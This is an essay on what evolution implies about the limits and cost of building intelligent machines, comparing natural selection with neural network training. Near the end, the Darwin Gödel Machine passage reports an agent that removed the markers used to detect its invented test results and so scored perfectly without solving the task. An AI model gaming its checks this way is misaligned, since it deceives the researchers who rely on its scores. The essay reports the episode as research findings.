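Culture changes which traits are useful, but it doesn't end selection. As long as people differ genetically and the differences affect how many children they raise, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection still hold. Miles also gives no reason why culture should always begin at the same level of intelligence. A species with a much better memory than ours might have started to share ideas later in its evolution, and so had a higher limit on its intelligence. Even if Miles were right that evolution stops improving minds once culture begins, that wouldn't prevent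 people from building more intelligent machines.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) devised a test for proposals to improve human beings with drugs or genetic changes. The test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge, is to explain why we have not already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. A proposal with no good explanation probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of explanation: conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, people may want something other than fitness, or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement.

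Food is the clearest example of how conditions have changed. A brain 10% larger than ours would need about 27 more kilocalories a day, roughly a quarter of a banana. That might have mattered to a hunter-gatherer in a lean season, but it hardly matters to someone with a supermarket nearby. The demand is heavier in newborns, whose brains account for about 60% of their energy use. Most of the energy a mother gave her baby therefore went to its brain, even when she was short of food herself.

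Birth also limited brain size, because walking upright constrains the shape of the pelvis and so the size of head that can pass through it. Caesarean sections have partly removed this limit. The brain could instead grow more after birth, but that would mean a longer childhood, which was much riskier in the past than it is now. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that a treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would pass their test, since we can see why it would have harmed our ancestors and why it might help people today.

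Stimulants that let people sleep less are harder to justify, because sleep does more than save energy. Nobody fully understands its other functions, and a drug might interfere with them. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less.

The demands on brains have also changed. Hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten, and noticing movement at the edge of vision could be more useful than concentrating on a page. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematics and literacy, because there has been little selection specifically for either. If so, human ability in these subjects is very weak evidence of how far such ability could go.

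### What helps a group but not its cleverest member

The traits people want are not always the ones that increase fitness. In many modern societies, for example, people with higher IQs tend to have fewer children. This mismatch could also have existed in the Stone Age. A commenter on the sceptic's post pointed out that an individual can save calories by having a smaller brain and relying on everyone else's intelligence.

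Suppose a mutation makes a person a better inventor but lowers their fitness by 0.5 units. Their inventions add 10 units of fitness, shared equally among a group of 50. The inventor gains 0.2 units and loses 0.5, so selection removes the mutation, even though it would leave the group 9.5 units better off. The mutation could still spread if enough of the benefit went to relatives who also carried it. Otherwise, the better people are at copying, the less an inventor gains over everyone else. Developers who want a machine to invent things can count all 10 units as a benefit of building it.

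### Designs that evolution could not reach

Evolution could not make some improvements, however useful they would have been. Cells can't make high-performance silicon chips, for instance. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the human appendix, which people would probably be better off without. A surgeon can remove it in one step, but evolution would have to shrink it gradually, and a smaller appendix gets infected more easily.

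Other improvements may not have had time to spread. One commenter on the sceptic's post cites an estimate that people have had language for 50,000 to 150,000 years, or 2,000 to 6,000 generations. If a mutation became useful with language, gave a 0.1% advantage and started out in 0.01% of the population, only about 4% of people would carry it after 6,000 generations.

Harmful mutations also limit intelligence. A mutation that reduces the number of surviving offspring by 1% lasts about 100 generations on average before selection removes it (1/0.01). If every child has one new mutation of this kind, the number each person carries will level off at about 100, where selection removes old ones as fast as new ones arise. Biologists call this burden mutation load. Some of these mutations impair the brain, so a person with unusually few might be cleverer than anyone alive today without any new beneficial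 genes. Software doesn't have this problem, since a computer can copy a program without errors.

Food, birth, slow growth, free-riding and mutation load could each have stopped human brains short of what was possible, and none of them limits a computer in the same way. Computers need electricity, but their size isn't limited by the width of a mother's pelvis. Still, the challenge doesn't prove that minds far above the human level are possible. Bostrom and Sandberg warn against assuming too readily that engineers can do better, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't.

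### Whether brains stopped growing

Fossils suggest that human brains grew intermittently, which counts against the sceptic's further assumption that selection pushed hard until it met a limit. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined measurements from fourteen studies and found that brains changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. Someone who applied the sceptic's argument 800,000 years ago, after 700,000 years without growth, would have wrongly concluded that brains had reached their useful limit.

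Selection may not have been strong either. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the rate biologists observe for traits in living populations. A thousand such steps in the same direction would have added 150 standard deviations, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. The selection differential measures how far the individuals who bred differed from the average. Bostrom and his colleagues cite a selection differential of only 0.0004 per generation for brain weight in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago.

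Some earlier humans had larger brains than people today. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports an average braincase volume of 1,415 ml for Neanderthals as a whole, 1,567 ml for ten late Neanderthals, and 1,499 ml for 29 *Homo sapiens* from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. So growing a brain somewhat larger than ours was physically possible, though these samples are small and we can't test how intelligent Neanderthals were.

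Human brains then seem to have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss over the past 10,000 years at 100 to 150 ml, or about 10%. Smaller bodies might account for some of this, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank more than bodies did. The timing and cause are less certain. In González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model, brains shrank by only about 20 g, and did so about 180,000 years ago.

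Even if brains really did shrink by 10%, people need not have become much less intelligent. A 10% loss is about one standard deviation of brain size. Bostrom and Sandberg give the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability as about 0.33, and the 2021 version of their paper gives about 0.4. If the correlation exists entirely because larger brains make people more intelligent, a loss of one standard deviation would lower IQ by 5 or 6 points (0.33 or 0.4 × 15). Better algorithms in the brain or better nutrition could make up for that, so we can't infer from brain size whether selection for intelligence stopped.

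### What ancient DNA shows about recent selection

Genes offer a more direct test. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration and mixing between populations change gene frequencies even without selection, so the researchers used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should have been. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common in different places by more than ancestry explained, it had probably been under selection.

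They found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection in the past 10,000 years. They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait, as measured in people today. The score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over that period, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, while the variants linked to brain volume showed no sign of selection.

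Migration could produce a false trend if the correction for ancestry were imperfect. The researchers checked the schooling result using variants measured in East Asians, among whom ancestry varies in unrelated ways, and found the same trend. Family studies, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the home their parents provide, gave weaker support. The genetic trend is therefore probably real, but it is much less certain that people became cleverer.

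A polygenic score captures only part of the variation in a trait. If the score explained 10% of the variation in test results, its correlation with them would be 0.32, and a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations in results, or 3.5 IQ points. This estimate assumes that the variants had the same effects in ancient farmers as in people who go to school. Akbari and his colleagues stress that nobody could have measured schooling or test scores in societies without writing. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured them for reasons unrelated to thinking.

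The results still count against Miles's claim that culture leaves selection with nothing to act on, since hundreds of variants were under selection long after language appeared. But they don't show that selection steadily favoured intelligence. In Iceland, selection lowered the genetic score for schooling in the past century. If the genetic trend did reflect intelligence, selection favoured it for thousands of years and then stopped or reversed, even though it was no less useful to people. That would mean the fitness return to intelligence had changed, but it wouldn't show whether more intelligence was possible.

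### Whether greater ability brings power

Even if cleverer minds are possible, they might achieve little. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of objections to arguments that AI could cause human extinction, Grace (2022) questions how much an individual's intelligence is worth. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of knowledge and cooperation that built up over many lives. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of what society already makes, not technology that is twice as good.

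The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as clever as John von Neumann working on it. Grace infers that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society.

This is a good argument against fearing a single such machine, but a developer can run many copies of a model. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters, and that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. Grace also expects AI to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the advantages a society gives its members.

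Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is useful but doesn't put them in charge. Money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust also bring power, and AI systems may have few of these.

One reply is that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Grace replies that in chess, about 2,000 Elo rating points separate the best players from the worst, which means the best should score 100,000 times as many points as the worst when they play each other (10^(2000/400)). Computers reached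 amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. The human range in chess is therefore wide, though chess ability isn't general intelligence.

The elephants and gnats are a weaker example because they seldom compete for the same things. When two sides compete repeatedly, a small advantage can be decisive. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each round, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. This assumes that both sides start as equals and that the rounds are independent. An AI without money or legal rights wouldn't start as an equal, and people could change the rules after losing a few rounds.

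### How much room there is above people

Grace uses "headroom" to mean how much better than people it is possible to do at a task. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and a brilliant designer can't make a fork twice as good, because existing forks are already nearly as good as forks can be. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. Small errors in weather measurements grow so quickly that greater intelligence may not extend forecasts by much.

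There is more room to improve on human performance where thinking time is the main delay, or where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in mind, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall, but considers the question open.

Some creative work turned out to have plenty of room for improvement over human performance, at least in speed. In the comments on *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, one reader describes a professional concept artist who spent three days on a picture, then concluded that Midjourney, an AI image generator, had made a better one from the same prompt in under a minute. This example relies on one artist's judgment of a single picture.

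Mathematics offers a clearer test, because other mathematicians can check a proof. Grace notes that an AI able to solve a problem just beyond the best mathematician would also surpass all of society on that measure, since nobody else could solve it either. AI may not be able to do the same in medicine, where trials on patients take time however clever the researcher is. Proving a theorem also doesn't give an AI money, so even if AI could far surpass humans at mathematics, that wouldn't answer Grace's doubts about power.

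### Whether intelligence could keep growing

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes a stronger prediction, that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are many times more intelligent than people. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence, because rapid growth usually slows. A model published in 1960 similarly predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

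Bostrom's formula makes the disagreement precise:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Suppose optimisation power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, growth is only linear. Bostrom gets infinite growth in a finite time by assuming that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles.

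Thorstad expects each improvement to take more research effort than the last, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Bottlenecks would slow progress too. If AI makes nine tenths of the work 100 times as fast and can't speed up the rest, the whole job becomes only 9.2 times as fast. However fast AI does its share, the whole job can't become more than ten times as fast. Chips also need energy and factories, and transistors can't shrink much below the size of a few atoms.

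These obstacles are more serious for thousandfold growth than for a modest lead over people. Thorstad accepts that rising difficulty may not seriously hinder research only a little beyond present knowledge. A tenfold speed-up would also be large by ordinary standards, since it would fit ten years of research into one.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance in fields such as chess, Go and weather prediction. Whether the gains are linear depends heavily on the units, and intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which to use. Every 400 Elo points multiply the ratio of expected scores by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in that ratio. Similarly, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but allows plans about ten times as long. If a plan fails when any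 step goes wrong, and we accept a 10% risk of failure, it can have about 10 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 105 at 99.9%.

Thorstad asked opponents for a measure that showed consistent exponential improvement, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. The length of the plans a system can carry out may qualify. If the error rate at each step halved every year, that length would roughly double every year, even though accuracy at each step would rise by less each year.

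Even a steady doubling of that kind would be weak evidence for runaway self-improvement. If developers kept adding people and computing power as the plans grew longer, we couldn't tell from the trend alone how much of the growth came from AI systems improving their successors, or whether each improvement was getting harder to find.

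## How machine training differs from natural selection

Natural selection and neural network training both keep changes that lead to better results, without anyone needing to understand why those changes help, but they differ in most other ways. People who use evolution to judge how hard AI is to build, or how suddenly it might improve, assume that the two processes work much alike.

| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
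|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Low error or a high score on tasks that developers chose |
| What carries the design | DNA, from which each body grows a new brain | Weights, which computers copy exactly |
| Where changes come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | A calculated slope for every weight |
| What limits size | Food, birth and copying errors | Chips, electricity and money |

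As Christiano argued, a useful ability may not spread by natural selection if it adds little to fitness, whereas developers can reward the ability itself. So the lack of intelligence in most species is only weak evidence about what training will produce. But training favours anything that raises the score, including behaviour the developers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

The two processes also differ greatly in speed. We can estimate the difference by comparing how much information each can add to a design per step.

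### The speed limit on selection

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A DNA letter can take four forms, so it holds up to two bits. Selection adds information to a genome by making some letters more common than chance alone would.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* estimates how much information a species can gain through natural selection. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which is equivalent to three yes-or-no answers. The species therefore gains at most three bits per generation, however long its genome is. Yudkowsky later added that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population didn't match his limits. When the programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation, the amount of information the population could maintain scaled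 with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a rate ten times lower allowed a hundred times as much.

Sexual reproduction probably explains the mismatch. The physicist David MacKay analysed a model in which a genome has G places, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. The population doubles in every generation and the fitter half survives. If all variation comes from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation, because two good mutations that arose in different individuals can end up in the same child instead of competing.

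Suppose G is 10,000 and half of the places are right at the start. Without sex, the population corrects one place per generation, so it needs about 5,000 generations to correct the rest. With sex, MacKay's formula gives a gain of about 31 places per generation at first, and the whole genome is right after about 250 generations. The model also predicts the inverse-square pattern in Wei Dai's program. But it assumes that each place adds to fitness independently. Many real genes are useful only in combination, so real populations probably gain less from sex than the model predicts.

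Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which doesn't need that assumption:

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. To calculate it, take each type's share of the population, multiply by its relative fitness w and by log₂(w), and add up the results. If half of a population leaves 20% more offspring than average and the other half 20% fewer, then

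C = 0.5 × 1.2 × log₂(1.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 × log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.03 bits

For a sexual population of 10,000, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that adds up to 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues give this example to show how fast information could accumulate under the right conditions, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong, and strong selection is less efficient. Changing conditions may also have reversed earlier gains.

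Strong selection is inefficient. Suppose that only one individual in 10,000 carries a new gene, and only that individual reproduces. The gene takes over in one generation, a gain of log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. But selection had to determine the parent of each of the 10,000 offspring, and every choice had the same result. Weak selection on many genes wastes far less. In one of the paper's simulations, a population of 40 maintained 88 bits across 1,000 places in the genome, with less than a tenth of a bit at each. Earlier estimates of the limit were much lower because they assumed strong selection.

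With a limit of one bit per generation, selection could have added 30 kilobytes of information to the human genome in the 240,000 generations since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. With a limit of 600 bits, it could have added 18 megabytes, about 2.4% of the genome's capacity. Much of that information would have gone into immunity, diet and the rest of the body rather than the brain.

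### A direction for every weight

Training can calculate how to improve a network instead of waiting for a helpful mutation. After the network processes an example, a method called backpropagation works backwards through the calculations to find how the error would change with each weight. This takes only about twice as much computation as processing the example, even if the network has a billion weights. To get the same information by changing one weight at a time, a developer would have to run that network a billion times.

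Changing all the weights at random does little better. In a network with n weights, a random step typically moves about 1/√n of its length along the line of steepest descent. With a billion weights, a small random step therefore changes the error about one thirty-thousandth as much as an equally long step in the direction of steepest descent, and half the time it increases the error.

The new information comes from the data, so a billion slopes calculated from the same example don't provide a billion bits. If a language model gave the next fragment of text a one-in-eight chance, seeing that fragment supplies three bits. A training step that uses a million such fragments supplies up to three million bits, 5,000 times the 600 bits in the evolutionary example. The network retains only some of this, but training goes through many steps in the time an animal needs to grow up.

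Machine training is more like natural selection when developers use reinforcement learning and reward a model only for whether its finished answer is right. Each attempt then provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. Similarly, an animal's whole life affects selection only through the number of offspring it leaves, though a life lasts much longer than an attempt.

Unlike evolution, backpropagation needs a formula that connects each weight to the error. No such formula connects a DNA letter to an animal's number of grandchildren. Mutations can alter anything the genome affects, from the chemistry of neurons to the layout of the brain, whereas backpropagation normally adjusts only the weights in a layout that engineers have already chosen.

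### A genome too small to describe a brain

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this with the space needed to list the brain's connections. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each, and identifying the neuron each connection leads to takes 37 bits. The full list would need 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

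A genome has room to list every connection in a small nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which would take roughly 58,000 bits to list, and its genome can hold 200 million bits. The human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain, so it has to encode general rules, such as which types of neuron connect to which others nearby. A rule like that takes up little room and can apply to millions of neurons, but it can't record what a particular person knows.

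In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability could get through such a bottleneck. They represented the genome as a small neural network that predicted the strength of each connection in a much larger one from short labels on the two neurons involved. This compressed the standard networks they tested by several orders of magnitude. Before any training, the reconstructed networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On more complex tasks, the compression also helped them learn new but related tasks. A limited genome may therefore have an advantage, because it has to keep the general features of a circuit and leave out the details.

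A trained AI model doesn't have to pass through a bottleneck like the genome. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, or about 270 times the capacity of the human genome.

### The case that training is more like growing up

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people usually compare training to the wrong part of biology. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the engineers, because it produced the learning algorithm.

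Byrnes expects developers to design learning algorithms themselves rather than leave the job to an automated search. The people who built flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of random body plans. He thinks automated search works best for algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, but they rest on fairly simple principles, so people can design them.

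The information limit supports this argument. If a company trained 100 learning algorithms at a time for a month each and kept the best, it would gain log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, a month. After ten years it would have about 800 bits, roughly as much as 100 typed characters. That might be enough to adjust some settings in a human-designed algorithm, but not to find a new one from scratch. Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by blind search might run far more slowly than one that people understood, because nobody would know how to fit it to the hardware.

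Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, uses the same distinction to argue against a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope traces that growth to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, he calculates, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

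That figure assumes that one update in a brain adds as much information as a generation of selection. If an update adds one bit and selection adds 600 bits per generation, culture is only 200 times as fast. That would still be a dramatic change, so Pope's explanation doesn't depend on the larger figure.

AI developers spend most of their computing power on training the model itself. They don't train a model for billions of steps and then delete what it learned after making one small change to the code. Pope grants that they usually start each new model from scratch, but says that little computing power is wasted because each leading model uses far more than the last. If each uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + …). If each used only twice as much, the earlier models together would have used as much as the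 newest, and developers would gain much more from reusing their training.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, for example if AI systems took over AI research or collected their own training data. But he argues that neither process works the way human evolution did, so the human jump is not evidence of how abrupt the change would be.

### Where the objection falls short

Byrnes accepts that the comparison with evolution could work if training produced a model that starts out with a great deal of knowledge and can keep extending it without further training. He thought this unlikely, partly because training would favor learning ability less in a model that already stores the answers, and partly because developers would in effect have to solve the problem of learning twice. Current language models look more like this case than he expected. After training, developers fix the weights,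 but the model can still read unfamiliar material, work out something new and use the result later in the same task. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error, produced the procedure for doing this without an engineer writing it, much as evolution produced the brain's ways of learning.

The division between evolution and learning is also less clear in animals than Byrnes suggests. He thinks animals are born with instincts but no knowledge in the usual sense. Zador stresses how much they can do with very little experience. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. A neural network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to supply what an animal inherits as well as what it learns. On this view, training corresponds to evolution and learning combined, and AI seems to need more examples than animals do only because comparing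 training with an animal's learning alone leaves out the experience of the animal's ancestors.

Deployed models also have a milder version of the problem Pope describes. A model may solve a hard problem during a conversation and lose the solution when the conversation ends, because its weights don't change. If a million copies work separately and none of their discoveries reach the others, most of their learning disappears, as it did in animals without culture. A better way of collecting what the copies learn could therefore bring a large gain. But developers can already save a model's notes or train its successor on its best work, whereas human ancestors started with no way to pass on what they learned.

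A broader reply to both Byrnes and Pope is that evolution and training both select for results, regardless of how a brain or network produces them. So evolution is still an example of how a search that rewards only outcomes can produce abilities and motives that nobody specified. This reply supports claims about what could happen better than claims about how fast it would happen. It doesn't restore the argument for the 100,000-fold jump, which depended on animals losing what they learned.

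### Evolution as a tool for improving AI

Some AI researchers do use random variation and selection. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune language models, that is, to train finished models further for a particular task. Their method makes 30 versions of a model, each with a small random change to every weight, and scores their answers. It then moves the original model's weights towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below:

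new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

The formula uses each version's score relative to the average, so a below-average version counts negatively. The method then discards all 30 versions and makes new ones from the updated model.

The researchers tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 100, 50, 6 and 3 can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which make a model more likely to repeat the choices in its better-scoring answers. The numbers in the model names are their sizes in billions of weights.

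| Model | Correct before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, the evolutionary method matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many attempts at puzzles. The researchers used the same evolutionary settings for every model but tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run.

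This is surprising because a random direction lines up so poorly with the slope. Thirty random changes cover almost none of the directions open to a model with billions of weights, and earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more versions for far smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may require changing a model in only a few underlying ways. These models had already learned language and arithmetic through gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows that random variation can adjust a capable model, but it doesn't show that random variation could produce one from random weights with a reasonable amount of computation.

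They also trained a model to give short answers, rewarding only the length. Under GRPO with little or no penalty for straying from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolutionary method had no such penalty and didn't produce them. The researchers' explanation is that a trick that works only with very precise weights fails in most of the randomly altered versions of the model, so it earns little reward on average. This resembles the "survival of the flattest" in digital organisms.

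Other systems evolve computer code instead of weights. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model reads earlier programs along with their scores and proposes changes. An automatic test scores the new programs, and a database stores the promising ones for later rounds. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier general method, which dates from 1969. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, recovering about 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%.

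The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, applies the idea to an AI agent's own code. The agent uses a language model to write software, and it can rewrite its own tools and working methods but not the model's weights. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents. It is more likely to build on those that scored well and have few descendants, but it can also start from a weaker agent, since that may lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or without the ability to improve the part that makes the changes, did worse.

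One agent also cheated. The researchers had asked for agents that stopped inventing the results of software tests they hadn't run, and they detected these inventions by special markers in the agents' output. The agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. This was a form of breeding, because people chose the goal and controlled the copying, but selection still rewarded the score rather than what the researchers wanted.

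In both systems, a language model trained on an enormous amount of human code proposes the changes, so far more of them are useful than random mutations would be. Neither system invented a new learning algorithm to replace the one behind its language model, which Byrnes doubted an automated search would do. Both systems show that selection becomes much more efficient when something intelligent supplies the variation, an advantage evolution never had before humans began to breed plants and animals.

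### Which lessons from evolution carry over

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced general intelligence at least once. This shows that general intelligence is possible, however little machine training resembles natural selection.

The genomic bottleneck puts a rough limit on how complex the inherited design for learning can be. The genome's contribution to human learning fits into 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body, although a child also needs a womb to grow in and people to learn from. If most of the brain's ability to learn comes from compact rules, engineers may not need to write a very large design. But a short design can still be hard to find, just as guessing a ten-digit combination can take up to ten billion tries.

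The evolutionary record is a much poorer guide to timing. We can't convert 240,000 generations into a number of training steps, because a generation may have added one bit of information or several hundred, and we don't know how many of those bits had anything to do with intelligence. Estimates of the computing power required are uncertain too. Repeating evolution could take far more computing power than engineers need, because they can skip much of its work. But that amount would be a reliable upper limit only if they could also reproduce the conditions that led to human intelligence.

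Whether intelligence is easy to build depends on what engineers start with. Backpropagation adjusts a design far faster than mutation does, and AI systems can learn from recorded human knowledge, which no early human had. Evolution had the advantages of billions of years and of testing in the real world. Records of AI training therefore show how hard machine intelligence is to build better than any calculation from fossils or genes does.

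## What general ability has cost in machine learning so far

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. We can use their estimate to compare the computation used in training with the computation needed to rerun evolution.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals, because testing each candidate takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and a test of intelligence plausibly means simulating a brain as it develops and learns. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Most insects probably have far smaller brains, so this count is probably too high. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect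 the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with at most 10^18 neurons between them.

To fit a billion years into one, the computer has to run all these neurons a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = 10^25 × 10^9 × operations per neuron per second

The last factor depends on how detailed the simulation is. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so we can also convert each speed into a total.

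| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Speed needed (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating many neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with each neuron split into many parts | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

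Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34. At 10^31, each neuron would perform only one operation every 17 minutes. They may have applied the thousandfold saving from abstract models twice, which would produce that number.

The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, or about 10^15 times as powerful in a century. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, did 10^16 operations per second. At that rate of growth, it would have reached about 10^31 after a century, which just meets the published low end but is only a thousandth of the corrected figure.

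In 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that the computation done over the course of evolution totaled about 10^41 operations. Cotra used this estimate as one of several biological benchmarks for how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI. The estimate is close to the lowest total in the table.

All these totals assume that evolution on Earth wasn't unusually lucky. If only one planet in a million produced intelligence, a reliable rerun would need a million times as much computation. But Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste. Engineers could, for example, set candidates a graded series of intelligence tests and stop producing mutations that have always been lethal. They might also be able to judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether such savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude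 (factors of ten).

### What developers have spent

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training on text. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, and considered 3 × 10^26 among other figures.

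The lowest total for evolution, 3 × 10^41, is more than 15 orders of magnitude above the training figure of 10^26. With the most detailed models of neurons, the gap is more than 25 orders of magnitude. Tripling the training figure to allow for the largest machine learning models narrows the gap by only half an order of magnitude.

Rerunning only the last stage of human evolution would also take far more computation than training a model. Simulating 10^18 very simple neurons for the six million years since the split from chimpanzees would take about 2 × 10^35 operations.

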